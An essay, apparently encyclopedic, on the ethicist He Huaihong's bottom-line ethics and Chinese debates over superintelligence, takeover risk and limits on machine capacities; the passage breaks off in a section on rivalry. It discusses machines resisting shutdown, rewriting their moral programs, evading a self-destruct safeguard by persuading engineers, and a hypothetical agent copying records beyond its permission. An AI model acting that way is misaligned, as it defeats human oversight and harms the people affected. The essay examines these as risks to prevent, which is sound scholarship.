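# He Huaihong on human–machine relations and limits on machine power

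## He Huaihong and bottom-line ethics

He Huaihong (何怀宏; He is the family name) is a Chinese ethicist and a professor of philosophy at Peking University. Chinese readers know him for his translations of the American philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick, and for bottom-line ethics (底线伦理), his view that a few basic duties bind everyone, whatever their ideal of the good life. He later asked whether machines more intelligent than people would endanger humanity, and he argues for restricting what such machines can do. He applied bottom-line ethics to this question, though he had developed it since the 1990s to rebuild public morality in China, which had lost its old moral code and, in his view, had not yet found a new one.

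### Career and writings

He Huaihong took his doctorate at Renmin University and has led the ethics group in Peking University's philosophy department, according to a University of British Columbia profile. In the 1980s he worked mainly on Western philosophy. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Huaihong He* credits him with ten major translations from that period, including Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (translated jointly) and Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Rawls defends redistribution toward the worst off, while Nozick defends a state that does little beyond protecting people from force and fraud. Both hold that some ways of treating a person cannot be justified by a gain in total welfare, and He agrees.

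From the 1990s he wrote on ethical principles, as in *A Theory of Conscience* (良心论), and on Chinese history. *Hereditary Society* (世袭社会) and *Selection Society* (选举社会) are histories of Chinese society from the standpoint of traditional justice. "Selection" refers to the recommendations, and later the examinations, through which imperial China chose its officials. He also wrote *Morality, God and Man* (道德·上帝与人), on religious belief and modern society. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, published his first book in English, *Social Ethics in a Changing China*, in 2015. As a fellow of the Berggruen China Center in 2019–2020, he planned to study ethics in the high-tech era, civilization and desire, and war and peace.

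He discusses artificial intelligence in essays, interviews and a book, *Does Humanity Still Have a Future?*, in which he treats the question of machines as part of a wider criticism of material civilization.

### The basic duties

He gives his clearest short definition of bottom-line duties in a newspaper essay on a public scandal, *从范美忠风波看道德底线问题* (2008) ("The moral bottom line, seen from the Fan Meizhong affair"). They are duties that a person must perform and is criticized and condemned for neglecting. At their core are old prohibitions common to the moral codes of all civilizations: do not kill, do not rob, do not deceive. He also states them positively, as letting people live, and live with dignity, and letting them speak and take part in discussion as equals. He adds giving some help to people in danger and meeting the basic requirements of one's occupation. He leaves the full list open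 and says a society must agree on it through discussion that is as broad and equal as possible.

In Brookings' *New Principles* (2015), the English version of an article he first published in 2012, He Huaihong argues, partly on grounds of equality, that these duties bind even people who never agreed to them. Some duties come with an office or occupation, but others arise simply from being a person, so everyone owes them equally. The golden rule, that you should treat others as you would have them treat you, expresses this equality. He Huaihong derives from it the instruction to treat people as people, and from that the prohibitions on killing, stealing, lying and sexual violence.

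He also appeals to agreement, arguing that every civilization, religion and legal code shares the intuitions that nothing can justify killing the innocent and that people need some basic social order to reduce their exposure to danger. This support is weaker, because many historical codes forbade killing and theft among members of the community but permitted both against slaves or foreigners. He therefore needs the appeal to equality to extend these protections to everyone.

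An everyday case shows how the duties work. In a talk in Washington, printed in Brookings' *The Chinese Discourse on Moral Decay in the PRC* (2015), He Huaihong described a common fear in China. Passers-by hesitate to help an old person who has fallen in the street, because some people fake an injury and extort money from whoever picks them up. Suppose that the passer-by is a salesman who thinks a good life is a rich one, and the old man is a Buddhist who thinks wealth is a distraction. Even if they never settle that disagreement, the salesman owes the old man some help, if only a call for an ambulance, because he is in danger, and the old man owes the salesman the truth about how he fell. The duties also depend on each other in practice, because once enough people lie, helping becomes risky and fewer people help.

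The 2008 scandal raised the harder problem of where the duty to help ends and heroism begins. Fan Meizhong, a teacher, fled his classroom ahead of his pupils when an earthquake struck, and later published a defence of his conduct. He Huaihong argues that an ordinary company employee who ran out of an office would probably have met no moral censure. But a teacher has some responsibility for protecting pupils, who are often minors, and Fan did almost nothing for them. He Huaihong accepts that an earthquake, unlike a slowly sinking ship, leaves no time for thought. However, he does not put everything down to instinct, since a teacher with a strong habit of responsibility would hardly have left without even a shout. In his view, Fan's published defence made matters worse because it offered a momentary failure as a rule for others. Still, he does not say that Fan should have died for his pupils,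 since people can forgive someone who does not make that sacrifice, even though they admire those who do.

Fan later debated a critic, Guo Songmin, on television. Guo interrupted him repeatedly, called him a "bastard" and at one point walked out, and much of the public's sympathy moved to Fan. He Huaihong's explanation is that Guo had now crossed the bottom line too, by denying Fan an equal hearing.

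These cases help show how bottom-line ethics differs from a legal minimum. Courts do not punish people for interrupting an opponent, and in many places they do not punish a stranger for walking past someone in trouble, but He Huaihong counts both as moral failures. He also treats morality as more permanent than any particular political system, so a law can itself fall below the moral bottom line.

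Bottom-line ethics differs from an ethics of virtue or perfection in whom its standard addresses. In the Brookings talk, He said that imperial China expected its officials to be like sages and asked far less of ordinary people. A society of equals needs one standard for everyone, so that standard cannot fairly demand what only a few can reach. He welcomes individuals holding themselves to a higher standard, but denies that society should put the pursuit of the highest values ahead of basic obligations.

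Utilitarians judge an act by the total welfare that results from it, so on a simple utilitarian calculation, killing one innocent person is right if it benefits others enough. He Huaihong holds that nothing can justify such a killing. Consequences still matter a great deal in his theory. He wants above all to avoid mass death and social collapse, and this aim can conflict with the prohibition on killing when one innocent person's death would save many others. The basic duties forbid the killing even then, but they do not resolve the conflict.

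### Western and Confucian sources

He Huaihong credits Immanuel Kant with the distinction between norms, which everyone must respect, and values, which people may pursue in their own ways. The same distinction underlies Rawls's priority of the right over the good, in which a society first sets fair rules and its members then pursue their different ideals within them. He Huaihong also takes from both philosophers the idea that reason and a sense of justice distinguish human beings. People use reason to order their own lives and a sense of justice to order a society together.

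Rawls gives equal basic liberties priority over his other principles of justice, but He Huaihong puts the preservation of life ahead of liberty. He defends this order in *终点的回溯* (2016) ("Tracing back the end point"), an article on Francis Fukuyama's thesis that political history ends in liberal democracy. He traces three principles to three classic social contract theorists: the preservation of everyone's life to Thomas Hobbes, the protection of basic liberties to John Locke, and equal welfare to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A society must satisfy the earlier principles before the later ones, and may not violate an earlier principle to satisfy a later one. So it may not take away basic liberties for the sake of equal welfare, or pursue liberation at any cost in lives.

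The principle of life has two parts. It forbids direct killing and cruelty, and it requires that everyone have the basic material means of survival. Some Western thinkers would reply that a right to liberty already includes a right to life, which would make a separate principle unnecessary. He disagrees for three reasons:

- Most states in history were not liberal democracies, yet they could still do better or worse at keeping people alive. A principle of life therefore applies to far more of history than a principle of liberty.
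- Life and liberty can conflict. In an emergency, for example, it may be right to override someone's property rights for a time to save other people's lives.
- History can go backwards. He cites the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, whose leaders offered no better political order and still caused deaths on an enormous scale, and the genocide in Rwanda.

He Huaihong repeats the psychologist Steven Pinker's figure of 36 million deaths in the rebellion. That figure is probably far too high, because it relies on a fall in census counts during a war that also wrecked the registration system. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that a few armed men can quickly undo a civilization's achievements, which the two cases support.

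The ranking is politically risky. He links the preservation of life to state capacity, liberty to the rule of law, and equality to democracy. A government could use the first link to excuse almost any restriction by declaring an emergency. He replies that his conservatism has limits, because its purpose is to protect all lives and not the interests of a privileged class. That rules out some abuses, but it does not settle how grave or likely a threat to life must be before it justifies a loss of liberty.

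To explain moral motivation, He turns from Kant, who distrusted feeling as a basis for duty, to the Confucian philosopher Mencius. Mencius held that all people have a feeling of compassion (恻隐) and that virtue begins in this feeling, together with shame, modesty and a sense of right and wrong. The word for conscience in the title of *A Theory of Conscience*, 良心, also comes from the *Mencius*. In the Brookings chapter, He treats compassion as the source of all morality. He recalls the case of Yueyue, a two-year-old girl in Foshan: in 2011 two vehicles ran over her, and dozens of people ignored her. He refuses to call such events a moral collapse. He argues that people still have compassion, but that other influences have often weakened it until it no longer guides what they do.

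The other main Confucian element is reciprocity (恕), the rule against doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. Traditional Confucian ethics dealt mostly with people who knew each other well, but He Huaihong extends reciprocity to strangers and connects it with tolerance.

His largest change is to remove the hierarchy. The old Confucian code had three "guidelines" (三纲), under which the ruler guided the subject, the father the son and the husband the wife. He calls his replacement the "new principles" (新纲常), and its three guidelines are:

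- **The people set guidelines for the government** (民为政纲). Those who hold power must answer to the citizens.
- **Rightness sets guidelines for human beings** (义为人纲). The basic duties bind all people equally.
- **The living set guidelines for all things** (生为物纲). People should treat the natural world according to a principle of survival and coexistence.

He Huaihong keeps the form of command and constraint but changes who answers to whom. In his reading, the Confucians supported the old hierarchy because they wanted peace, continuity and the protection of life, but they mistook the institutions of their own time for permanent principles. He retains those aims without the institutions. The third guideline covers everything in nature but places duties only on humans, because in his account only humans have consciousness and reason.

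### Whether a minimum is enough

Critics can object that any minimal morality is too thin to guide a society. People might refrain from killing, stealing and lying and still be cold, unequal and without common purpose. The prohibitions would also give them little help in deciding how much to tax, what to teach or which risks to accept.

He concedes part of this, writing in the Brookings chapter that any set of moral principles can to some extent only be a framework. Its incompleteness makes it universal and leaves room for judgment. He then supplements the framework with fuller beliefs, adapting five traditional objects of reverence: heaven, earth, country, family and teacher. These beliefs give the duties emotional and spiritual support but do not directly tell anyone what to do. He accepts that some people will hold only some of them.

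This answers the complaint about coldness well, since a society can have rich beliefs without forcing them on everyone. It works less well for policy. He notes that the duty to provide for people's material needs leaves open whether they should have a basic, a decent, an ample or a fully equal share, and that the choice brings liberty into conflict with equality. The "new principles" also go well beyond a minimum, since they include constitutional democracy and harmony with nature. He argues for both, but a person could accept every prohibition on his short list and reject either one, so the universality he claims for the list does not extend to the new principles.

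### From basic duties to technology

In the Brookings talk, He Huaihong said that for a society as a whole, ethics and law should give priority to basic obligations and to "preventing the worst things from happening". Applied to technology, this means averting catastrophe before pursuing the greatest benefits, and he came close to saying so in the same talk. He argued that always trying to be the fastest is dangerous, and he was wary even of urging people to be the best, preferring to aim for what lasts. Dinosaurs lived on earth for more than 100 million years, he said, while humans went from hunting and gathering to states and writing in little more than 10,000, and he asked whether humans would last as long as the dinosaurs. His 2016 article on Fukuyama ended by calling on people to guard against disasters that could threaten the survival of human civilization.

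*基因工程的伦理动机与消极后果预防* (2020) applies the priority to genetic engineering. He argues that when the consequences of a new technology are hard to predict, ethics has to act in advance by examining people's motives and forecasting results. He warns that idealistic aims, especially perfectionist ones, may turn out badly, and that experiments in editing human reproductive cells carry enormous risks. Scientists' self-discipline is not enough, he argues, so governments must strengthen legal regulation. He draws this practical conclusion himself, although the article's abstract does not mention bottom-line ethics by name. He reaches a similar conclusion about artificial intelligence, proposing limits on what machines can do.

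Applying basic duties to technology requires an addition to the theory. A person about to kill or deceive someone can usually recognize what they are doing. A researcher who edits an embryo or builds a more capable machine may harm no one, or may contribute to a disaster that nobody intended. The prohibition on killing does not specify how small a chance of disaster is small enough. He Huaihong asks for foresight to fill this gap, so much of his argument depends on forecasts, which people who accept the same basic duties can still disagree about.

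## Relations with things, with persons and with machines

He Huaihong approaches artificial intelligence by comparing three relations, named in the title of his essay 人物、人际与人机关系. Human–thing relations (人物关系) are how people relate to and treat non-human things, including animals, nature and artefacts. Interpersonal relations (人际关系) are those among people, the traditional subject of ethics. Human–machine relations (人机关系) are those between people and intelligent machines, which are artefacts but may come to act like agents. The title of a second essay, 奇点临近：福音还是噩耗 ("The singularity is near: good news or bad?"), raises the question of what happens if machines surpass their makers.

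### Why a machine fits neither older relation

People are slower and weaker than many of the animals they control. They dominate things because their intelligence lets them make tools, plan ahead and work together in large numbers. He Huaihong's guideline for the natural world assumes a similar gap in intelligence, since it places duties only on humans. A flood or a tiger can be dangerous, but nobody expects it to keep a promise or worries that it will govern.

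The gap in power between human beings is small. Hobbes argued that people need a common authority partly because they are so nearly equal that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies. The golden rule works best between people who can each imagine being in the other's place.

An intelligent machine starts out as a thing, because people design, build and own it. Once it sets its own aims, people can no longer relate to it simply as a thing. Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, makes this distinction in 人工智能时代的人文主义 ("Humanism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence"). For Han, weak AI carries out purposes that people give it, and people can stop it whenever they like. Artificial general intelligence would learn, act and choose goals for itself, so he calls it an "artificial agent" (人工自为者). If intelligence is what put people above things, such a machine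 would rank above people if it were more intelligent than its makers. It would still not be a person. It would have no parents or childhood, and it might not share human feelings or the rough equality of strength that makes people deal fairly with each other.

Some people already sense this kind of in-between being. The roboticist Chen Xiaoping heads the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Hou Naizhen (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese survey of Chinese AI ethics, describes Chen's account of an experiment with Jiajia, a conversational robot from the University of Science and Technology of China. The participants clearly felt that Jiajia was neither a person nor a thing, and Chen concluded that a third kind of being might be emerging. The experiment is better evidence of how the participants saw Jiajia than of what Jiajia is, and Chen himself observed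 that people usually do not care whether the emotion a robot displays is real.

Other Chinese philosophers see the machine's status differently. According to Hou's survey, Duan Weiwen (2017) calls current AI a "quasi-subject" because it imitates what a subject does without having a will or self-awareness. He also doubts that one should set "the human" against "the machine" at all. Every system has people who control it, people who designed it and ordinary users, so much of what looks like a human–machine relation is a relation among people through a machine. Dai Yibin (2020) denies that robots can be moral agents, since they have no mental states, but allows that people might still owe moral treatment to some of them, such as a care robot that has mastered language and looks after an old person.

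Li (2024), in *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence*, holds that ethical relations and ethical order belong only to humans, so even a super AI would not overturn the human ethical world. Yang Qingfeng (2025), by contrast, argues that AI's change from tool to agent is a rupture rather than the steady improvement of a tool.

Duan's point is a real difficulty for a scheme of three relations because it fits most present harms well. When a hiring program discriminates, its designers and the company that uses it are to blame. The point applies less well to the case that worries He Huaihong, in which nobody controls the machine any longer. Whether the machine has an inner life also matters little in that case. Han gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go, learned by playing against itself and went on to beat the best human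 players without needing self-awareness.

### From the singularity to a threat

The singularity (奇点) is the supposed point after which machine intelligence outgrows human understanding and control. Han expects AI and related technologies to improve health, lengthen lives, widen human knowledge and relieve people of heavy, repetitive work. He also grants that a superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field, might dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity.

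Four premises lead from He Huaihong's question to the conclusion that superintelligence threatens humanity. The list is a reconstruction of the reasoning and does not use his wording:

1. Machines may come to surpass people in intelligence.
2. When one party is much stronger than another, the stronger sets the terms on which they live together.
3. People cannot count on the goodwill of machines that are stronger than they are.
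4. If things went badly, people could not undo the loss.

The argument does not require that machines be hostile, or even that they probably will be. To rebut it, a critic therefore has to do more than describe a good outcome, and show either that the bad one is too unlikely to plan for or that people could recover from it.

The argument also does not depend on a sudden explosion of intelligence. Han thinks the change will unfold gradually, unlike a singularity. This would give people more time to react, but they could still lose control in the end.

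### Will machines surpass people?

Chen Xiaoping discussed the fear of machine rule in a December 2019 article. According to Hou, Chen argued that machine rule was not a near-term prospect, because no AI specialist had predicted it and no firm evidence showed that it must happen. He thought that in the long run people should face the risk, but through scientific research rather than guesswork. He was also concerned about job losses and about misuse, such as breaches of privacy and unfair or unsafe systems. He warned that slowing an industry because it has problems only delays solving them.

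Many of Chen's contemporaries went further. Song reports in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that many Chinese philosophers are not convinced that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence. According to Han, the mainstream view in 2019 was that artificial agents would not appear in the foreseeable future, because it was hard to see how a machine could combine its own purposes with emotion and imagination.

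Recent developments have weakened these doubts. In a July interview in People's Daily (2026), Zhu Konglin describes AI as moving from a passive tool that follows instructions to a machine that makes decisions. Models and agents now write plans, make preliminary medical assessments and operate equipment on their own, and they take part in company decisions. They do so without the emotions that the older view assumed would accompany such abilities. Chen's narrower claim has held up better, since being able to run equipment does not mean ruling anyone. But he put the question off for lack of evidence, and there is now much more evidence that machines can act without step-by-step direction.

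Han's objection is different and would hold even if machines kept improving. He argues that pessimists imagine machines growing ever stronger while humans stay the same. He asks the reader to suppose that the earliest modern humans had worried about cooking as people now worry about AI, because cooked food would enlarge their brains, lengthen their lives and make some of them much cleverer than others. If they had banned it for those reasons, the civilization that pessimists want to defend would not exist.

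In his view, today's equivalents are gene editing, implants and brain–computer interfaces. A person with a memory chip might learn far faster, and might acquire some skills, such as calculation, without training. Han adds that people have made every advance in AI so far, which shows that their abilities are growing too. If people stopped improving themselves, AI would remain at its present level and threaten nobody.

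Han is right that the fair comparison is between machines and people who have machines to help them. His last step is much weaker. A better telescope lets an astronomer see further without improving the astronomer's eyes, and the benefit disappears if the astronomer loses the telescope. Similarly, AI adds to human power only while people control it. The step also fails to the extent that machines improve other machines, because AI could then advance while human ability did not.

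Han's own list of risks suggests that brain interfaces do not clearly solve the problem. Han warns that a device might contain a hidden back door through which someone could control or poison the attached brain. People who used interfaces to keep up with machines would depend on the very machines they were trying to keep up with. Han does not mention He Huaihong. Han's optimism is limited, since he calls humanity's final prospects uncertain and expects artificial agents to be competitors.

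### The case of animals

How people treat animals is the best evidence of how a more intelligent party treats a weaker one. People decide where most large animals live, which of them breed and when many of them die. A dog may live in comfort while a pig, which is no less intelligent, goes to slaughter at six months, because people want different things from them. People have wiped out whole species, also without malice, by clearing land for farms.

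People have also come to treat some animals better. In 道德关怀范围的持续扩展 ("The continuing expansion of the scope of moral concern"), Yang Tongjin (2020) describes moral progress as the spread of concern from the family to the clan, later to the nation and all human beings, and since the mid-nineteenth century to animals, plants and nature. He expects this concern to extend to robots. So a stronger party can accept limits on its own conduct, and a machine might too.

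But the animals had no say in this. People protected them, usually where it required little sacrifice, and can withdraw that protection. Even the kindest treatment of animals therefore supports the premise that the stronger party sets the terms. Yang's history is more relevant to whether the terms will be good, and the historical record on that is mixed, because industrial farming developed while concern for animals was spreading.

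The comparison fails in one important respect, which is that animals did not make human beings. People choose how to build a machine, what to train it on and whether to supply it with electricity. Han observes that an artificial system whose means of existence remained under human control could hardly become a true agent. This is the best objection to the second premise, since it shows that intelligence does not by itself confer power. Human control protects people only while they keep it, however, and they lose a little of it to every machine that runs equipment on its own.

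Stronger parties may also do better by cooperating. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could form a harmonious society of several kinds of intelligence. In game theory, self-interested parties often cooperate if they expect to keep dealing with each other and each has something the other needs. The second condition is doubtful here, because people would need to keep offering something that a superintelligence could not easily get elsewhere. Horses benefited from working with people for thousands of years, but their numbers fell sharply when engines took over their work.

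Han suggests that artificial agents would probably need to cooperate with each other, and he questions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a single superintelligence controlling the world. Several rival machines might restrain each other, as rival states do, but they might also reach an agreement that excludes people.

### A machine as a friend

Peng Guoxiang (2020) challenges the suspicion behind the third premise. He starts from the unity of all things (万物一体), an old Chinese idea that human beings and everything else share one life and one fate. On this basis, the Ming dynasty Confucian Wang Yangming extended compassion from one's relatives to birds and beasts, and then to plants and stones. In Hou's summary, Peng argues that the fear of conscious AI rests on anthropocentrism, the view that AI is only a tool for people to control, which rules out living together from the start. He adds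 that a machine with consciousness and feelings would be a human-like creature and might become a friend.

Song finds this openness widespread. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a digital being could be one more kind of super-being, and some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AIs as companions. She gives this as one reason there has been less panic about AI in China than in the West. He Huaihong does not fit her description well, although he was one of 17 thinkers who wrote for the volume she edited in 2020, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* announcement.

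Peng's argument refutes the view that conscious machines must be enemies. But the third premise is only that people cannot count on their friendship, and showing that friendship is possible does not refute that. The unity of all things also gives people a reason to care about machines without giving machines a reason to care about people, just as feeling compassion for a tiger does not stop it from attacking.

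The Confucian ethics that He Huaihong draws on gives a further reason for doubt, because it traces goodwill to compassion. Fu Changzhen (2019), another philosopher in Hou's survey, argues that robots lack the natural empathy on which human responsibility rests and can only react to situations. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, likewise asks whether anyone could give empathy to beings without feelings.

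Peng can answer this because he is discussing machines that do feel, but feeling might not be enough. Di Toro quotes Mencius's account of graded concern, in which the noble person is affectionate to family, humane to people in general and careful with things. If a machine learned that pattern and counted other machines as its family, it might show human beings only the weaker concern meant for people in general or for things.

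Engineers could try to build goodwill into machines. Han, though optimistic, doubts that it would last, because an agent that can copy itself can presumably also rewrite the moral program people gave it. Zhu says that systems in 2026 can already produce outputs whose logic people cannot fully predict. This unpredictability makes it hard to rely on their goodwill. Still, Peng may be right about how people should treat machines. If a machine could suffer, treating it purely as a tool would be wrong, and it might also make an enemy of a machine that could have been a friend.

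### Benefits against a loss without remedy

The natural objection to the fourth premise is that people recover from most disasters, but extinction leaves no survivors to put things right. Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, the German translator of the *I Ching*: "There is no situation without a way out." That is good advice for a person or a dynasty in trouble, but it does not apply to an extinct species such as the dodo.

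A more practical reply is that people could keep a way to reverse the process. Zhao Tingyang (2018), whose views Hou also summarizes, regards a machine that could invent language and reflect on its whole system as a fatal danger to humanity, and proposes installing a self-destruct program in advance. If the program worked, the loss would not be final. But it has the same problem as the moral program. A machine able to reflect on its whole system would be well placed to find and remove it, so the safeguard is most trustworthy in weaker machines, which do not need it.

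Li Chenyang, one of the philosophers Di Toro discusses, expects AI to end humanity "in an important sense", by which he means that people will lose their special status. He is fairly calm about this because people may discover that they were never so distinctive, and joining with advanced AI might take human existence into new territory. Zhao, by contrast, thinks losing humanity's position in the world is itself the fatal danger.

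Under bottom-line ethics, these losses differ in seriousness. Being less intelligent than machines would break none of the basic duties, and people could still live decent lives. Human extinction would violate the first principle, the preservation of life. Lasting subjection to machines falls between the two, and how bad it would be depends on whether people kept their lives, their dignity and some say in their own affairs.

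He Huaihong's priority on preventing the worst suggests being cautious about superintelligence even if a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Developing it ten years later than possible would delay its benefits by ten years, whereas developing it too early and permanently losing control could leave people with none of those benefits and without what they already had.

A delay also harms anyone who dies of a disease that an earlier machine would have cured. These deaths are irreversible too, and they must count in an ethics that puts life first. They do not outweigh a serious chance of extinction, which would kill the same patients and everyone else, but they might outweigh a very small chance of it. The case for waiting therefore depends on how likely the disaster is and how much a delay would reduce the danger.

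## Limits on machines' capacities, autonomy and self-awareness

He Huaihong proposes limiting what machines are able to do, a more lasting measure than delay, which only postpones the day when people must live with machines stronger than themselves. A capacity limit differs from a rule or value meant to guide a machine's choices. For example, a hospital can train a program not to open patients' records, or it can give the program no access to them. Withholding access protects the records even if training fails to stop the program from trying to open them.

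### What the limits would cover

He Huaihong's bottom-line ethics is about duties among people and contains no technical specifications for machines. But it puts preserving life first and gives priority to preventing the worst outcomes, which suggests that the machine abilities that matter most are the means of violence, general rather than specialized ability, independent action, and self-awareness. This list is an inference from his moral theory, not his own wording.

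Violence is the clearest case, since the prohibition on killing is the first of the basic duties. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Humanistic Machines*, Zhao Tingyang similarly called the possibility of turning AI into a weapon its most dangerous threat, and said it needs new boundaries and perhaps a worldwide agreement.

A specialized machine is easier to contain than one with general abilities. A program that only designs circuits cannot recruit human helpers or find the weak points in a power company's software. The more independently a machine acts, the less time people have to catch a mistake. If someone must approve each step, the machine cannot carry out a bad plan until that person agrees to it.

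The case for restricting self-awareness is weaker. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, suggested in an interview with Xinmin Weekly (2025) that fear of being switched off might lead a self-aware robot to protect itself, and that resentment might then lead it to harm people. But a machine without self-awareness could also resist being switched off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. There is also no agreed test for self-awareness, so a regulator could not tell whether a developer had complied.

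He Huaihong's call for governments to regulate genetic engineering in advance is the best guide to who should impose limits on machines. For AI, this means governments should restrict machines while developers are still building them.

Chen Xiaoping would treat the early stages more leniently. At a forum described in the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*, he argued that research, such as the study of deep learning algorithms, is usually value-neutral, while products are not, and that governments should regulate the two differently. A general-purpose model is hard to place in this scheme because developers don't train it for a specific field. It also acquires most of its abilities in training, before anyone turns it into a product. A capacity limit that applied only to products would let the developer use a dangerous model internally and would not address the risk of someone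 stealing a copy.

### Why limit ability before teaching values

Many engineers would rather give machines good values than restrict them. One difficulty is that people disagree about values. Wang Tian'en (2020), a philosopher in Hou's survey, observes that deciding which values to instil in an AI is even harder than deciding which values a person should hold.

This difficulty should trouble He Huaihong less than most people, because he believes all civilizations already share a moral minimum. Engineers could leave contested ideals aside and teach machines not to kill, rob or deceive.

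Even an agreed prohibition is hard to turn into instructions. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu uses the trolley problem to show why in "Confucian Robotic Ethics" (2017), which Hou summarizes. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The novelist Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A robot would break this law whether or not it diverted the trolley, so it may freeze. People face the same conflict between duties, but they can use their judgment.

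The values may also fail to take hold, or may not last, since a machine could, as Han Shuifa worries, rewrite its moral program. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) predicts that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, will prove ineffective for superintelligence. One likely reason is that people cannot reliably rate work they do not understand. Yi Zeng, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that nobody had yet given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades. His speech is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. If Zeng is right, limits are needed at least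 until superintelligence has such reasons.

The remaining argument for putting limits first is that a machine without dangerous powers does little harm, whatever its values. A chess program with values hostile to people could still only play chess. This argument is persuasive about physical force but much less so about conversation. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), discuss a 36-year-old American who, in August 2025, formed an emotional attachment to Google's chatbot Gemini, which had no body or weapon. He killed himself about two months later, and his father sued Google.

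Peter Hershock, a philosopher at the East-West Center in Hawaii, made a related point about whole societies at the forum that the Berggruen Institute describes. He argued that systems built to capture people's attention may take away humanity's chance to change course long before superintelligence is possible. A recommendation program would stay within nearly every limit on the list, because it is narrow and unarmed and nobody thinks it is self-aware.

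A weak machine with bad values can still ruin individual lives, so limits on machines' power cannot replace good values or ordinary consumer protection. But limits deserve priority where the danger is extinction, because it would be very hard for a weak machine to kill everyone.

Some philosophers would stop trying to instil human values in machines. Xia's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes replacing value alignment with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. But a machine that can recognize people as partners needs much of the independence, and perhaps the self-awareness, that a cautious designer would withhold.

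### A medical program and a general agent

A program that reads chest scans estimates the probability of a tumour, and a doctor decides what to do. Yang and colleagues class medical imaging as narrow AI because it works only within a specific task. They do not call it harmless, since narrow programs can reflect biased data or encourage doctors to rely on them too much. A faulty program could miss tumours in thousands of patients, but the hospital can check its answers against biopsies and stop using it. Such a program may read scans better than any radiologist without threatening humanity, so the limits need not prevent superhuman skill at one task.

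Suppose the hospital tells a general agent to reduce deaths from cancer. The agent reads patients' records, writes software, sends messages to staff and books the scanners. Without being told to, it might take scanner time away from patients it predicts are unlikely to survive, or copy confidential records to an outside service because the work goes faster there. Yang and colleagues explain that once a system can divide up a task, choose its methods and adapt to its surroundings, no single instruction fully determines what it does. The agent might use the same scan reader as one of its tools, but it is more dangerous because it can do a wider range of things and is free to do them without approval.

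Limits on generality and independence would allow the scan reader and rule out the agent, at least in the form described. Such a rule would have disrupted little when He Huaihong's chapter on AI appeared in the Berggruen Institute's volume in March 2020, because general agents hardly existed then. They are now widely used, so a strict rule would mean withdrawing products that many people rely on at work.

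A looser version would keep today's agents but deny them weapons, control of vital infrastructure, and the ability to copy themselves or build more capable successors. This version fits better with bottom-line ethics, which aims to prevent the worst outcomes rather than every bad one. Its weakness is that someone must notice when an agent has become too capable. Yang and colleagues warn that the boundaries between levels of ability are blurred and that risk can jump.

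An essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (2026), *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* ("AI legislation in China: from preventing risk to seeking fit"), suggests a different test. It splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into a system's intelligence (智) and its power to act (能), and traces many of AI's risks to a mismatch between the two. It argues that the law should fit both to the task (事). The AI that reads scans passes this test because it understands its one task well and can do almost nothing else, while an agent that can cancel operations fails if it barely understands medicine.

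This is a sensible way to regulate the agents of 2026, and it avoids treating all AI as the same. It is less useful against the danger that worries He Huaihong, because a superintelligence might have immense power and equally great intelligence, and people would still have lost control of it.

### Du Yanyong's ceiling and Zhao Tingyang's self-destruct program

Du Yanyong (2016), another philosopher in Hou's survey, comes closest to proposing a policy of capacity limits. He recommends designing ethics into AI products, limiting where people may use AI, and limiting its level of intelligence. He argues that AI will bring many risks that nobody can predict, even if machines never surpass people as the physicist Stephen Hawking feared they would.

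Limits on use are easier to enforce than limits on intelligence. A government can ban a diagnostic program from the courtroom and punish a judge who consults it. To cap intelligence, the government would first need to measure it, which is hard because machine abilities are very uneven. A system may predict protein shapes better than any chemist but be unable to plan a journey. A cap would probably have to apply to particular dangerous skills, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computer networks.

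Zhao would let machines become more capable but prepare for when they turn dangerous. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding describes the self-destruct program as a kind of bomb that goes off when an AI system attempts to modify its own programming. This partly answers the worry that a clever machine would remove the device, because removing it would itself be a modification. But the machine could instead persuade an engineer to remove it, or leave its own code alone and write a new system without one. The device would also have to distinguish forbidden changes from developers' frequent updates.

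According to Ding, Zhao relies on two conditions besides the bomb: boundless energy, such as very efficient solar power, so that people and superintelligence need not compete for it, and a new world political order. Abundant energy would remove one cause of conflict, but machines might still compete with people for land, metals or computer chips.

The proposals differ most in what happens when they fail. If Du's ceiling is slightly too high, people get a machine somewhat more capable than they intended and can lower the ceiling for the next one. If Zhao's bomb fails, the superintelligence already exists and there may be no second attempt. Du's method is more restrictive in ordinary times, because people give up useful abilities every day to prevent a disaster that may never come. He Huaihong gives priority to preventing the worst outcome, which favours Du's ceiling, though the bomb could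 still serve as a second barrier.

### Rivalry and lost benefits

A country or company that limits its own machines may fall behind one that does not. If everyone reasons this way, they all race, including those who would have preferred that nobody did.

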